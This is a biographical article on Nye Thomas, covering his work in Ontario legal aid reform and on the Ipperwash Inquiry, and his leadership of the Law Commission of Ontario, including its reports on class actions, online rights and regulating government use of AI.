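# Nye Thomas: legal policy career and leadership of the Law Commission of Ontario

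## Education and early work in legal aid and public inquiries

Aneurin (Nye) Thomas is a Canadian legal policy researcher who became executive director of the Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) in 2015 and still held the post in October 2026. The LCO is an independent law reform body at Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto. It chooses a legal problem, researches how Ontario law handles it, consults the people affected and recommends changes to governments, courts or other institutions. It cannot make law, so its recommendations take effect only if those with the power to act on them do so. Thomas had worked under the same constraint before, in legal aid research and on a public inquiry.

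Thomas took a BA at the University of Toronto, a first law degree (LLB) at Queen's University and a master's in law (LLM) at New York University. The Law Commission of Ontario's staff page, *Our Team* (2025), lists these degrees without dates. When he was appointed, the Law Commission of Ontario (2015) also listed earlier senior posts at the Libel Defense Resource Centre, York University's Centre for Public Law and Public Policy, the Ministry of the Attorney General and the Ontario Legal Aid Review, also without dates. The first firm date in his career is 1997, when his name appeared on two studies of a legal aid system in serious trouble.

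### Legal aid in the 1990s

Legal aid means publicly funded legal services for people who cannot afford a lawyer. From 1967 the Law Society of Upper Canada, which licenses and disciplines Ontario's lawyers, ran the province's scheme as the Ontario Legal Aid Plan. Most of the money went on certificates, which Warner's *A Primer on Legal Aid in Ontario* describes as vouchers. A client who passed the financial test took a certificate to a lawyer in private practice, who billed the plan. The province set the hourly rate but not the total spending, because anyone who met the criteria had a right to a certificate and the government paid all the resulting bills. Two smaller services ran alongside certificates. Community clinics dealt with housing, social assistance and other "poverty law", and duty counsel were lawyers at the courthouse who helped people arriving without one.

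This arrangement broke down in the early 1990s. A recession made more people poor enough to qualify, changes in law and policy led to more criminal charges, and family and child welfare cases also increased. The federal government, which shared the cost, stopped tying its contribution to need. At the height of the recession, the plan issued more than 200,000 certificates a year, according to Legal Aid Ontario, the agency that later replaced it.

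In September 1994 the province and the Law Society agreed on a fixed legal aid budget, and the Law Society then cut services to stay within it. The Auditor General of Ontario described the cuts in *Legal Aid Ontario* (2001). The legal aid plan reduced hourly rates to 5% below their 1994 level, limited lawyers to ten billable hours a day plus any extra time in court, and capped each lawyer's legal aid fees at $187,500 a year. By April 1996 a criminal defendant could get a certificate only if a conviction was likely to mean jail, and a family client only if a spouse or child was in danger. The number of certificates fell from 129,683 in 1995/96 to 74,792 the next year, but the average cost per certificate kept rising. In the late 1990s the system had about as much money as in 1991/92 but gave certificates to between a third and a half as many people.

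Reformers therefore had to decide who should run legal aid, since a lawyers' regulator was deciding how much public money went to lawyers. They also had to find a basis for setting the budget, now that funding was no longer open-ended, and decide whether private lawyers working on certificates should remain the normal way to serve poor clients.

### The two studies of 1997

In April 1997, the Osgoode Hall law professors Fred Zemans and Patrick Monahan published *From Crisis to Reform*, a report commissioned by the Donner Canadian Foundation, a private funder. The work took a year and cost about $140,000. Sources differ on Thomas's role. York University's announcement, *New Report by Osgoode Hall Law School Profs Urges Creation of Independent Agency* (1997), names the two professors as authors and Thomas as the lead researcher who helped them distil eight background papers by Canadian and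 British scholars. Osgoode's library catalogue lists all three as authors on both the report, Zemans, Monahan and Thomas (1997), *From Crisis to Reform*, and its companion volume of papers, Zemans, Monahan and Thomas (1997), *A New Legal Aid Plan for Ontario*. It seems fair to credit Thomas with much of the research and to treat the policy positions as primarily those of Zemans and Monahan, who defended them in public.

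They wanted to move legal aid from the Law Society to a new independent agency, Legal Aid Ontario, with a provincial board and eight regional ones. They accepted the fixed budget but wanted a multi-year funding agreement. The agency would have its own research and evaluation unit and would put more duty counsel into criminal and young offender cases. It would also test other ways of delivering services, including contracts that give a lawyer a block of cases and a community clinic for family law.

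Mossman (1998), in a review also titled *From Crisis to Reform*, argued that her Osgoode colleagues had put controlling costs ahead of meeting needs. They never explained how a government should set a fixed budget or which services a poor client should get, and left those choices to the new agency's board. Their governance plan closely resembled a provincial task force's 1974 proposal, but they did not ask why that one had failed. She was sharpest on staff lawyers, who draw a salary instead of billing by certificate. Zemans and Monahan had conceded that research showed neither model to be reliably cheaper, and wanted staff lawyers mainly as a counterweight to a private bar that could withdraw its services in a dispute. Mossman replied that a salaried service does hold spending down, because the number of lawyers limits the amount of service, however many clients need it. The auditor's later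 figures give some support to her worry about fixed budgets, since the old plan ended its four years of capped funding with a net surplus of $126 million, largely because it had issued fewer certificates.

The second study was the Ontario Legal Aid Review, a task force the province set up in December 1996 under John McCamus, another Osgoode law professor. According to the review's *A Blueprint for Publicly Funded Legal Services*, its job was to go through every legal aid program and identify what the province should reduce, maintain or enhance. The panel included an accountant and a social worker. It sent a discussion paper across the province, held public hearings on about five trips, and visited courthouses to observe. The catalogue entry for its report, McCamus, Trebilcock and colleagues (1997), *Report of the Ontario Legal Aid Review*, lists Thomas third of four names, ahead of L. Newton.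 The LCO says only that he held a senior post at the review, so how much of the report he wrote is unknown.

McCamus's panel also recommended an independent agency, but it began by assessing what clients needed. It proposed keeping and widening the mix of certificates, clinics and duty counsel to "narrow the gap between full representation and no representation." It also wanted experiments with staff lawyers and contracting. The panel thought a legal aid agency should contribute to law reform because it is well placed to notice which court procedures waste money. It asked the government to commit to adequate and stable funding over several years.

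Much of this went into the Legal Aid Services Act, 1998. The Act created an independent agency called Legal Aid Ontario (LAO), a name Zemans and Monahan had used, which took over from the Law Society on 1 April 1999. Non-lawyers held the majority on its board, a McCamus recommendation that one speaker welcomed in the Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *36th Parliament, 2nd Session* (1998). Nancy Austin, who ran the ministry's legal aid project, told a committee that the Act's purposes were mostly those McCamus had outlined. LAO could provide legal aid through certificates, clinics, staff offices or other methods, with private lawyers as the foundation for criminal and family work.

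The bill left out the funding commitment. In the same hearing, recorded as *Legal Aid Services Act, 1998* (Legislative Assembly of Ontario, 1998), the opposition member Annamarie Castrilli complained that the bill protected only the clinics' money, and only for three years at current levels. McCamus was enthusiastic about the bill, but at a later sitting, published under the same title, he noted "with some dismay" that refugee and immigration law was missing from the services LAO had to provide. The new agency also did not quickly settle the argument over delivery. In 2001, the auditor found that LAO had not designed its pilot projects to allow a fair comparison of staff and private lawyers, and that it still had no comprehensive assessment of its clients' needs.

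### The Ipperwash Inquiry

From 2004 to 2007, Thomas worked on the Ipperwash Inquiry, which examined the killing of Dudley George. A public inquiry is an official investigation, led by a commissioner, that reports on events and may recommend policy. On 6 September 1995, an Ontario Provincial Police (OPP) officer shot George, an Aboriginal protester, during a standoff at Ipperwash Provincial Park (Intercontinental Cry, *Ipperwash inquiry hears final arguments*, 2006). The occupation of the park stemmed from a much older grievance over the appropriation of the Stoney Point Reserve. Many people suspected that politicians had pushed the police into a hard response, and *The Ipperwash Inquiry* (Beare and Murray, 2005) gives that suspicion as the reason for the inquiry. Ontario established it in November 2003, with Sidney Linden as commissioner.

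The inquiry had two concurrent parts. According to Hedican, the first took evidence on George's death, in hearings from July 2004 to August 2006, and the second looked for ways to avoid violence at future Aboriginal protests. As director of policy and research, Thomas was in charge of the second part's staff work. The Ipperwash Inquiry's *Policy and Research (Part 2)* (2007) lists the components of that part as a research and consultation plan, a seven-person advisory committee, commissioned papers, meetings and symposia, projects by the parties, and closing submissions. Scholars presented the first six papers at Osgoode Hall in June 2004, and they disagreed with one another. Kent Roach set out four models of how governments and police might relate, from near-total police independence to close government control. Margaret Beare argued from thirty years of Toronto policing that, in practice,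 politicians were constantly involved in police decisions. Gordon Christie thought the government's special duties to Aboriginal peoples might require it to direct the police, possibly even in operations.

In June 2006 the inquiry turned this research into three short discussion papers for the parties, listed in the Ipperwash Inquiry's *Discussion Papers Prepared by the Inquiry* (2006). At least two were issued under Thomas's name. Thomas (2006), *Discussion Paper on Police/Government Relations*, poses twenty questions and makes an argument, although he notes that neither the commissioner nor the staff had reached any conclusions.

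The argument begins with a gap in the law. By convention, the police control "operations" and elected governments control "policy", but Thomas knew of no statute, regulation or formal policy in Ontario that defined either term or "police independence". The Police Services Act barred municipal police boards from directing their chiefs on specific operational decisions, but it placed no such limit on the Solicitor General, the minister responsible for the OPP. Other ministers and officials, who had no statutory role, also seemed to give the police guidance during particular incidents. In *Campbell and Shirose* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held that police officers are independent of the government while they investigate crimes, but it did not consider how far that independence extends or whether it covers the policing of a protest, which was the issue at Ipperwash.

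Thomas doubted that a better definition would be enough, because a policy question can first arise in the middle of an operation. He suggested that an operational matter might become a policy matter if it affects constitutional rights or third parties, involves other jurisdictions, or sets a precedent, or if the officers in charge have no protocol to follow. Aboriginal occupations would often meet several of these tests, particularly where protesters assert a treaty right. A complementary approach was to let ministers give policy directions but put them in writing, and perhaps publish them. He wrote that if "policy" and "operations" could not be defined precisely, transparency and accountability would be crucial under any definition.

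He also acknowledged that many experienced people probably believed that the integrity of the individuals involved was the best safeguard, that the existing system worked, and that costly new structures would clarify little. A written record is also hard to keep in a fast-moving crisis, when it matters most. He offered no solution to this problem in the paper and asked the parties how they would keep such a record.

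His second paper, Thomas (2006), *Discussion Paper on Policing Occupations and Police/Aboriginal Relations*, discussed what makes Aboriginal protests distinctive, how the Ontario Provincial Police (OPP) prepared for them, and what First Nations police services could contribute. The OPP, whose conduct was under examination, called the part on occupations "extremely helpful in identifying the issues" in its *Closing Submissions*.

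Linden released the final report on 31 May 2007. The recommendations are his, whatever preparatory work the policy staff did. He urged police to act as peacekeepers in conflicts with Indigenous communities and called for a secure legal foundation and more resources for First Nations policing. First Nations leaders and the province later agreed to work together on the policing recommendations, according to Grand Council Treaty #3. Linden also wanted independent evaluations of the OPP's framework for handling such incidents, with meaningful First Nations participation. Anishinabek News reported in *Policing 'critical incidents' after Ipperwash* that none had been carried out fifteen years after the framework was introduced.

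### Policy director at Legal Aid Ontario

Thomas's last post before the LCO was director general of policy and strategic research at LAO, the agency he had helped to argue for in 1997. The LCO gives no starting date for this post. McCamus was chair of LAO by the time Thomas left. Thomas worked on lawyers' fees, standards for the lawyers on LAO's panels and assessments of client needs. The auditor had found such assessments missing in 2001.

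He was also accountable for three strategies for people the ordinary service reached poorly: Aboriginal clients, people with mental illness or addictions, and victims of domestic violence. This description comes from the Law Commission of Ontario's appointment notice, *Nye Thomas officially takes the helm on December 15* (2015), which does not specify how much of the work he did himself. The first strategy goes back at least to Legal Aid Ontario's *Development of LAO's Aboriginal Strategy* (2008), which combined a consultation on service problems with twelve immediate initiatives for First Nations, Métis and Inuit people living on or off reserve. Ryan Fritsch, a policy counsel who later followed Thomas to the LCO, led the mental health strategy from 2012 to 2016. The notice has no figures on the three strategies' results.

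The project most closely tied to Thomas is the expansion of financial eligibility for legal aid. By 2014, Legal Aid Ontario had not raised its income limits since 1996. A single person who earned more than $10,800 a year before tax did not qualify for full representation. Global News, in *How the Ontario budget allows more people to qualify for legal aid* (2014), put that limit at roughly half the poverty line. The 2014 provincial budget included $95.7 million for three annual increases of 6%, which would raise the limit by about 19% in total, to roughly $12,860. The Ontario Ministry of the Attorney General, in *Giving More Ontarians Access to Affordable Legal Services* (2014), promised that the full plan would eventually make another million people eligible, more than doubling the total.

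The first increase came in November 2014 and the second in April 2015. The attorney general told Canadian Lawyer (2015) that together they made 250,000 more people eligible. Thomas left that October, so others oversaw the third increase in April 2016. LAO then counted 1.4 million eligible people, up from 1 million before, in *Legal aid eligibility threshold increases another six per cent* (Legal Aid Ontario). After a fourth increase, the changes had added just over 500,000 people, about half the promised million, at a cost of $153 million, according to Legal Aid Ontario's release of the same title (2017).

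Wider eligibility also cost more than LAO had planned. LAO ran deficits of $14 million in 2015/16 and $26 million in 2016/17. Warner reports that Ontario's Auditor General blamed rising demand from refugees and LAO's decision to loosen the criteria for certificates so that it could keep unspent provincial money. More people qualified than LAO had projected. It scaled back the expansion in December 2016 and balanced its budget the next year. Thomas had led the expansion project and left partway through the first deficit year, but Warner attributes the decision to loosen the criteria to the agency and names no official.

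The 2019 provincial budget was a much bigger setback. It cut the province's funding of LAO by about 30%, and LAO cut $9.6 million from the clinics' funding and moved some bail and family work from certificate lawyers to duty counsel. The income limits still kept rising. By April 2020 a single person could earn up to $18,795 and still get a certificate. This was well above the earlier limit of $10,800, but below Statistics Canada's 2019 low-income line of $21,899 for someone living alone in a large city.

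## Running the Law Commission of Ontario since 2015

Thomas joined the Law Commission of Ontario (LCO), which had a small staff, from one of the world's largest legal aid plans. The LCO's board chose him after a six-month search led by the Osgoode dean, Lorne Sossin. The board's chair, Bruce Elman, announced the choice on 29 September 2015. Thomas started on 19 October as executive director designate and took over from Patricia Hughes, the founding director, on 15 December. Hughes had run the LCO since September 2007 and produced twelve final reports, according to the LCO's *Patricia Hughes retires from the LCO on December 15*. The LCO's advice had helped shape Ontario's 2009 law on dividing pensions, and a former labour minister credited another report with informing a bill on workplace standards.

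### How the commission works

A Conservative government abolished Ontario's earlier law reform commission in 1995. The province created the LCO in late 2006. Library Boy's *Ontario Creates Law Reform Commission* (2006) reported that much of the LCO's money would come from outside government, to make it less vulnerable to political change. The founding partners were the Ministry of the Attorney General, the Law Society, Osgoode, the deans of Ontario's law schools and the Law Foundation of Ontario, which makes grants for access to justice. Patrick Monahan, whose 1997 legal aid report Thomas had researched, sat on the first board.

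The ministry is no longer listed as a funder. A Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) newsletter still named it as one when Andrew Pinto became chair in 2018, but the LCO's *Class Actions* (2019) did not. The LCO's *How We Make Change Happen* lists the current funders as the Law Foundation, the Law Society and Osgoode, with in-kind help from Osgoode and York University. It is unclear why the ministry stopped paying. The ministry still appoints a board member, and one of its lawyers worked at the LCO as "counsel in residence" during the class actions project.

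Each founding partner appoints one board member, another member represents the judiciary, and the board can add more. Under the Law Commission of Ontario's *Good Governance Policy* (2025), the board makes the final decisions on projects, final reports, the strategic plan and the budget. It also hires the executive director and reviews their performance. Thomas sits on the board without a vote and leaves the room for part of each meeting. The policy reserves no decisions to him. The commission describes him as responsible for producing its advice, so his influence presumably comes from running the staff and from the proposals and drafts he brings to the board.

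Some projects begin with a public call for proposals, such as the one in Lakehead University's *LCO’s Call for Proposals*. Government interest in a topic helps its chances but is not decisive because, as the Law Commission of Ontario has argued, it is hard to predict what a government will want by the time a complex project ends. Once the board approves a project, a staff lawyer usually leads it with help from an outside advisory group. LCO researchers rarely start as experts in the subject, according to an account of the LCO's methods from the Canadian Forum on Civil Justice. They learn it from the advisers, commissioned papers, focus groups and responses to a published consultation paper, and then write a final report for the board.

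The LCO also brings in people on secondment, such as Ramani Nadarajah of the Canadian Environmental Law Association, who led its environmental accountability project in 2022–23. Carolino (2026) reported in *Law Commission of Ontario adds Ramani Nadarajah to board of governors* that Nadarajah joined the board in October 2026 as the Law Foundation's representative.

### The aims of 2015

In an interview with the Law Commission of Ontario's newsletter that autumn, Thomas said the LCO had to renew its funding within 18 months. He also wanted to write a new strategic plan and finish its current projects. He hoped the LCO would eventually become "a law reform leader in Canada".

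The Law Foundation of Ontario announced grants to the LCO in 2016 and 2018 (*Law Commission of Ontario*, 2016; *Law Commission of Ontario*, 2018). It later renewed its support through Catalyst, which gives non-profit organisations core funding for three years at a time, and the Law Society also renewed its contribution. But the LCO now has fewer funders than in 2018, and the Law Foundation has called its own revenue "volatile" because it depends on interest rates. More than ten years after Thomas arrived, the LCO's *Strategic Plan 2026-2028* still lists expanded funding as a goal, along with establishing a financial reserve.

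The new strategic plan changed what the LCO worked on. The French text, Commission du droit de l'Ontario's *Plan stratégique 2017-2020* (2017), gave priority to technology and to legal issues affecting Indigenous peoples, along with wider public participation and more readable reports. Technology has since come to dominate. Four of the five current projects listed in Thomas's LCO biography in October 2026 are mainly about technology, and the other is about protection orders. Work on the Indigenous priority has produced less. Its clearest product is a set of preliminary recommendations from 2023 on the last stages of life for First Nation, Métis and Inuit peoples, which is listed among the final reports in the Law Commission of Ontario's *Consumer Protection in the Digital Marketplace* (2024).

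Thomas completed most of the larger projects he inherited. YFile, York University's news service, listed the LCO's research projects when he took over. Of these, the LCO published reports on legal capacity and guardianship in 2017, class actions in 2019 and defamation in 2020, and it now lists its work on the last stages of life as a past project. YFile also listed a project on regulating public space and future projects on parentage and community safety. None of these three had produced a final report by March 2020, and Thomas's LCO biography does not mention them. It is unclear whether the board dropped them or merged them into other work.

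National leadership is harder to measure. The best evidence is the national roundtable on deepfakes that the LCO held in June 2026 with some funding from its federal counterpart, the Law Commission of Canada.

### The class actions project

A class action is a single lawsuit on behalf of many people with similar claims. A judge must first certify it, which means deciding that it can go ahead as a class action. Ontario's Class Proceedings Act dates from 1992, and the LCO carried out the first comprehensive independent review of it. The LCO mainly asked whether class actions were meeting the three objectives the old law reform commission set in 1982: access to justice, saving court time, and "behaviour modification", or getting companies and governments to behave better. It also asked whether the Act still suited how lawyers and courts now handled these cases.

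Two outside academics, Jasminka Kalajdzic of the University of Windsor and Catherine Piché of the Université de Montréal, were the principal researchers. The catalogue entry for the report, *Class Actions* (Kalajdzic, Piché and colleagues, 2019), lists Thomas third of six authors. The team conducted more than 100 interviews, received 32 public submissions and built Ontario's first database of class actions. The LCO admitted that this empirical work was "only partially successful". There was little research on how long cases took, what they cost or how much settlement money reached class members.

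The LCO presented itself as independent of the interests on either side, a claim that needs slight qualification. One of its funders, the Law Foundation, also runs the Class Proceedings Fund, which helps plaintiffs with the costs of class actions. The report made recommendations about that fund, and the foundation's representative on the LCO board, the retired judge Stephen Goudge, chaired the project's reference group.

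The final report of July 2019 made 47 recommendations, many of them about delay. The court would dismiss a case unless, within a year of its start, the parties had set a timetable for certification and the plaintiffs had filed their material. Kolenda and Knoke explain that a law firm wanting to take over a case would have 60 days from the first filing to ask the court for "carriage", the right to run it. Lawyers would also have to report what happened after a settlement, including how many class members claimed money and how much was spent on legal costs.

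The proposal on legal costs was more divisive. In Ontario, the losing side normally pays part of the winner's costs. The Class Proceedings Fund's average costs payment rose from $50,000 a case in 2001 to almost $450,000 in 2017, according to Law Times' *Ontario should switch to no-cost class actions, law commission says*. The LCO wanted each side to bear its own costs at certification. The usual rule would still apply to trials, summary judgment and motions to strike, as Gowling WLG's *The Final Report LCO Recommendations for Class Actions in Ontario* sets out. "It's going to be controversial," Thomas told Law Times, though he defended the analysis as principled and practical. The LCO also urged judges to apply the existing certification test more rigorously, but did not ask for a new one.

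The government introduced Bill 161, the Smarter and Stronger Justice Act, on 9 December 2019, less than five months after the report. In its response, the Law Commission of Ontario credited the province with adopting its advice on case management, carriage, lawyers' fees, settlements, outside funding and appeals, but not on legal costs.

The bill also added two requirements for certification that the LCO had rejected. Under the "superiority" test, a class action must be better than every other reasonable way of resolving the claims. Under "predominance", the issues that class members share must outweigh the issues particular to each person. In a letter to the attorney general, the LCO wrote that it could not support the bill as drafted because these tests shifted certification "strongly in favour of defendants". It expected them to block many consumer, product liability and medical cases,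 and to make it harder to sue the province. Pinto signed the letter as chair of the board, according to Law Times' *Law Commission of Ontario reacts to changes to Class Proceedings Act*. Consumers Council of Canada's *Ontario’s class action law changes under fire* pointed out that the certification changes appeared to follow a joint submission that the banking and life insurance associations had made to the LCO.

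The legislature passed the changes in 2020 with both tests in place. The LCO still considers the project a success because Ontario adopted many of its recommendations. Kalajdzic told the University of Windsor that she was pleased about this, although she objected to the predominance test. The number of recommendations adopted somewhat overstates the project's success, because certification decides whether a class action proceeds at all, and one change there could matter more than a dozen improvements to procedure. The same bill included a simpler probate process for small estates, based on a report the LCO had finished in August 2015, just before Thomas arrived.

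### Rights online

Sue Gratton led the four-year defamation project and was the primary author of its final report. The LCO names Thomas among the contributors to the report's research or drafting. *Defamation Law in the Internet Age* (Gratton, 2020) started from the problem that the law had developed around newspapers and broadcasters. A person attacked online by a stranger can complain to the platform, which may ignore the complaint, or sue, which takes years and usually leaves the post up in the meantime. The report made 39 recommendations, including a new Defamation Act to replace the Libel and Slander Act. It left most of the rules on what counts as defamation to the courts.

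The main new idea was a notice system in which the person complaining would notify the platform, and the platform would pass the complaint to the poster without judging its merits. The poster would have two days to respond. If they did, the two sides would negotiate or go to court; otherwise, the platform would have to take the post down. This avoids asking Facebook or Google to decide what is defamatory, which the LCO thought they were badly placed to do. The drawback is that the outcome depends on whether the poster replies, not on whether the post is true, so an accurate post would come down if its author missed the notice.

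Ryan Fritsch, Thomas's former LAO colleague, led the consumer protection project. Its final report, in May 2024, made 32 recommendations about online contracts, which people accept with a click and rarely read. The central proposal was an explicit ban on deceptive and unfair online practices. Fritsch said in Law Times' *Law Commission of Ontario report calls for modernizing consumer protection* that Ontario's latest reforms had failed to deal with "dark patterns", web designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as pre-ticked consent boxes. The LCO also wanted contracts in plain language, a design code to protect children, and fines that rise with the size of the business.

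The final report came out at an awkward time, five months after Ontario passed a new Consumer Protection Act in December 2023. The LCO's project page, *Consumer Protection in the Digital Marketplace*, says the Act reflects several of the LCO's recommendations, so any influence must have come through its earlier work on the project. The final report was asking the province to amend a law that had only just passed and, as Blakes' *Ontario Law Commission Calls for Stronger Online Consumer Protection* noted at the time, still had no date for coming into force.

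In early 2026 the LCO announced two more projects. Fritsch leads the one on workplace surveillance, which covers both software that tracks workers' activity, location or biometrics and algorithms that score their performance. Ontario already requires some employers to have a written policy on electronic monitoring, and some platforms must disclose how their algorithms assign and pay for work. The LCO is examining whether workers need more protection than these disclosure rules give them. According to the LCO's *Workplace Surveillance*, a consultation paper was to be released during 2026.

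Susie Lindsay, who worked on class actions, leads the project on intimate images and deepfakes (here, realistic synthetic sexual images of real people made without their consent). According to the Law Commission of Ontario's *Intimate Images and Deepfakes*, Ontario is the only common law province without a civil statute on intimate images that people create, alter or share without consent. The LCO is studying who should be liable under such a statute, how quickly a victim could get an order to remove an image, and whether a specialised tribunal would work better than the courts. After the June roundtable, it planned to publish a report before the end of 2026. The LCO's turn towards technology also includes its work on AI in government and criminal justice.

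### Outside roles and public comments

The LCO's staff page, last edited on 19 October 2026, lists four current outside roles for Thomas, without starting dates. He is a member of the Law Society's Access to Innovation Committee, the Action Group on Access to Justice, the Strategic Advisory Committee of Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner, and the National Action Committee on Access to Justice. Then Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin set up the National Action Committee in 2007 to coordinate reform of civil and family justice across Canada.

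Thomas has mostly commented publicly on subjects close to his own experience. When the federal government promised more money for legal aid, he told a reporter that access across the provinces was "inconsistent", according to an undated notice from the Law Commission of Ontario (LCO). In April 2021 he welcomed Ottawa's decision to spend $18 million over five years to revive the Law Commission of Canada, which governments had closed in 1992 and again in 2006. He argued that any government could benefit from non-partisan advice at arm's length from government, the legal profession and economic interests (Raymer, 2021, *Lawyers laud Ottawa’s revival of Law Commission of Canada*). He also wanted the new body to consult well beyond lawyers and to look ahead to problems like technological change in the justice system. Both were already priorities in the LCO's 2017 plan.

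Thomas has now worked with four board chairs. Raj Anand, chair since 2020, stepped down in May 2026, and Neha Chugh, a criminal lawyer from Cornwall, Ontario, succeeded him. *Neha Chugh takes on chair mantle at Ontario Law Commission* (So, 2026) quotes Thomas, the executive director, welcoming Chugh.

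## AI in government decisions, 2020 to 2024

Thomas's legal aid work had dealt with people who could not afford to challenge a government decision. By the late 2010s, software was starting to shape such decisions, and Ontario had no law written for it. Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software to make, or help make, decisions about people. The software may decide a case itself, or it may give a score or warning to an official, who then decides.

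*Regulating AI* (Thomas, Chochla and Lindsay, 2021) gives examples of automated decision-making (ADM) from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Welfare agencies used ADM to decide or rank benefit claims and to flag possible fraud. Other public bodies used it to set priorities for housing and health services, or to estimate the risk that a child would suffer neglect. Criminal courts used it to predict whether a defendant released on bail would be arrested again or fail to appear.

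The Law Commission of Ontario reported on a digital rights roundtable with the Mozilla Foundation in 2018. In 2019, it published an article on automated decision-making and legal aid and held two forums on AI, one covering criminal justice and the other civil and administrative cases. It published the first of its main AI reports, a study of American bail courts, in 2020.

### The American bail tools

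The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO) published *The Rise and Fall of AI and Algorithms in American Criminal Justice* in October 2020. The LCO chose bail tools as its case study because they were probably the most widely used algorithmic decision tools in any country's criminal courts. Bail also requires a court to weigh a person's liberty against public safety, usually in a short hearing.

American reformers had promoted risk assessment tools as a way to make bail fairer. Thomas explained in Law Times' *AI use in U.S. criminal justice reinforced racialized decision-making* that they wanted to reduce the subjective judgments by police, prosecutors and judges that had led to harsher treatment of African Americans. The results disappointed many of them. *Harnessing the Power of AI Technology* (Silver and Christian, 2020), a commentary on the LCO's paper, reports that a tool in Broward County,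 Florida, was likely to wrongly flag Black defendants as future criminals. The Pretrial Justice Institute, an American reform group, decided that the tools could no longer be part of its solution.

Thomas had two main objections, one about the data and one about due process, meaning fair procedure. An invented example shows how they are connected. Suppose courts release 1,000 people from each of two groups, and 20% of each group, or 200 people, reoffend. Police watch the first group more closely and detect half of its offences, but only a quarter of the second group's, so they record 100 arrests in the first group and 50 in the second. A tool trained on those arrests scores the first group at 10% and the second at 5%, although both groups reoffend at the same rate. If a court treats any score above 7% as high risk, it will detain people from the first group and release people from the second.

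Thomas objected that arrest and sentencing records would carry generations of racialised policing and court decisions into the tools' predictions. Leaving race out of the data would not solve this, because previous arrests can carry much of the same information. An ordinary accuracy check would not catch it either. The tool predicted arrest rates of 10% and 5%, which match the police records, so it looks perfectly accurate.

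On due process, he objected that the resulting scores would be "very, very difficult to challenge". A defendant with a 10% score would have to find out that the tool counted arrests instead of offences, and then show that police detected more offences in one group than in the other. The tool's data do not include detection rates. The company that built the tool may also refuse to explain it. In *State v Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin court upheld a company's refusal to tell a man how its risk tool worked, although his sentence had partly relied on it. Silver and Christian think a Canadian defendant might do better, because the Supreme Court of Canada ruled in 2005 that a prisoner could obtain software information relevant to a claim under the Charter of Rights and Freedoms.

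The LCO responded with conditions for using such tools, including disclosure, better legal protections and wide public involvement in their design. Thomas told Law Times that their arrival in Canada was "not inevitable" and that policymakers had to consider whether to use them at all. Silver and Christian thought the LCO had moved past that question too quickly. They argued that transparency lets people see how a court reached a decision but does not protect them from the decision itself. The criticism is a little harsh, since the LCO did ask whether Canada should have a moratorium. But most of its advice concerned how to use the tools properly, and in the invented example full disclosure would explain the 10% score without making it fairer.

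Thomas also said, in the reporter's paraphrase, that Canada was exploring this technology but it was "not yet in operation". That may have been true of bail algorithms, the paper's subject, but it was wrong about criminal justice more broadly. The press had already revealed that Canadian police forces, including the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, were using Clearview AI, a facial recognition service. Slaw (2021), a Canadian legal magazine, pointed to a University of Toronto study of algorithmic policing in Canada published in September 2020, a month before the LCO's paper. Thomas's next paper also contradicted the remark. In April 2021, Thomas and colleagues listed confirmed use of facial recognition by police in Toronto, Calgary, Edmonton and Ottawa and by five more regional forces in Ontario, and announced a case study of DNA analysis software that Canadian courts were already using.

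### The case for binding rules

The LCO next looked at government as a whole. In late 2020 it ran workshops with the Ontario Digital Service, the provincial government's technology office, and summarised them in *Legal Issues and Government AI Development* in March 2021. Officials described tight timelines, poor data, old regulations and unclear legal rules. The LCO concluded that these problems were serious but manageable, and did not excuse a government from its duties on human rights and fair procedure.

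*Regulating AI* followed in April, with Thomas listed first of three authors. It focused on the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, then the only significant Canadian rules on the subject. Law360 Canada's *Report calls for proactive regulation to address government AI accountability gap* (2021) dates the directive to April 2019, while Thomas and colleagues consider it to have effectively come into force in April 2020.

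Under the directive, the senior official responsible for a program must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before putting a system into use. The assessment places the system at one of four levels, according to its likely impact. Higher levels bring stricter requirements for notice, explanation, peer review, staff training and human involvement. At every level, departments must test for unintended bias before launch, monitor the results and tell people how they can challenge a decision.

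Thomas and his co-authors admired this design, particularly the four levels, and rejected the simple split between "high" and "low" risk that the European Commission had proposed in 2020. They were less happy that the directive exempted national security and appeared to leave out criminal justice, so a federal body could apparently adopt predictive policing without following it. A directive is also an internal government instrument and, as the law professor Teresa Scassa had pointed out, gives individuals no rights they can enforce.

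The larger problem was that the directive covered only federal bodies. Provinces, municipalities, school boards, police services and child welfare agencies had no equivalent, although they make many of the decisions that affect people most. Ontario did publish a catalogue of its algorithmic tools, which listed eight in March 2021, including a COVID-19 screening questionnaire for courthouse visitors and several tools at the agriculture ministry. The LCO liked the catalogue but wanted to make it a compulsory AI registry, a public list of every AI system that public bodies use.

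Many governments and industry groups preferred voluntary guidelines. They worried that detailed laws would discourage investment, or that the technology would change so quickly that the rules would become useless or harmful. Some thought it was too early to legislate. Drafting a law was also hard. Members of a New York City task force could not agree on what counted as an automated decision system, and some feared that a broad definition would cover spreadsheets and internet searches.

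Thomas and colleagues replied that ethical guidelines are usually vague, depend on voluntary compliance and offer no remedy when a government ignores them. They considered the rights at stake too important to leave to such guidelines. They argued that lawmakers often have to define new technologies, and that clear rules can help innovation by giving the public a reason to trust it. They proposed a "mixed model" in which a statute would set the basic duties on disclosure, impact assessment, discrimination, remedies and independent oversight, while directives and technical standards would cover particular uses.

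This is a good answer on enforcement, and the mixed model also partly addresses the worry about speed, since a government can usually revise a standard faster than a statute. The American evidence supports it less firmly than the LCO suggested. Bail tools spread there before comprehensive legislation and caused harm, but that does not prove legislation would have prevented it. In the invented example, the tool would have satisfied a law that required only an accuracy test. To prevent the harm, the law would have to require a check on how far arrests reflect actual offending, which is much harder to do.

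Thomas made the case more bluntly in Canadian Lawyer's *‘The train is coming’*. He said AI could bring "extraordinary benefits" as well as proven risks, and that governments should write rules before the problems arrived. He wanted provinces to pass laws similar to the federal directive. The headline phrase was his, and it fits awkwardly with his "not inevitable" six months earlier, though in 2020 he was discussing risk tools in criminal courts and in 2021 the whole public sector. In both interviews he wanted legal protections in place before governments adopted the systems.

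### Accountable AI

In May 2021 Ontario began consulting on a Trustworthy AI Framework, whose promises included "no AI in secret", and the Law Commission of Ontario (2021) made a submission that June. A year later the LCO published its longest list of proposals in *Accountable AI* (Law Commission of Ontario, 2022). The paper lists Susie Lindsay as principal author and Thomas next among the contributors. Its 19 recommendations concern civil and administrative decisions, such as those on benefits, child protection and immigration.

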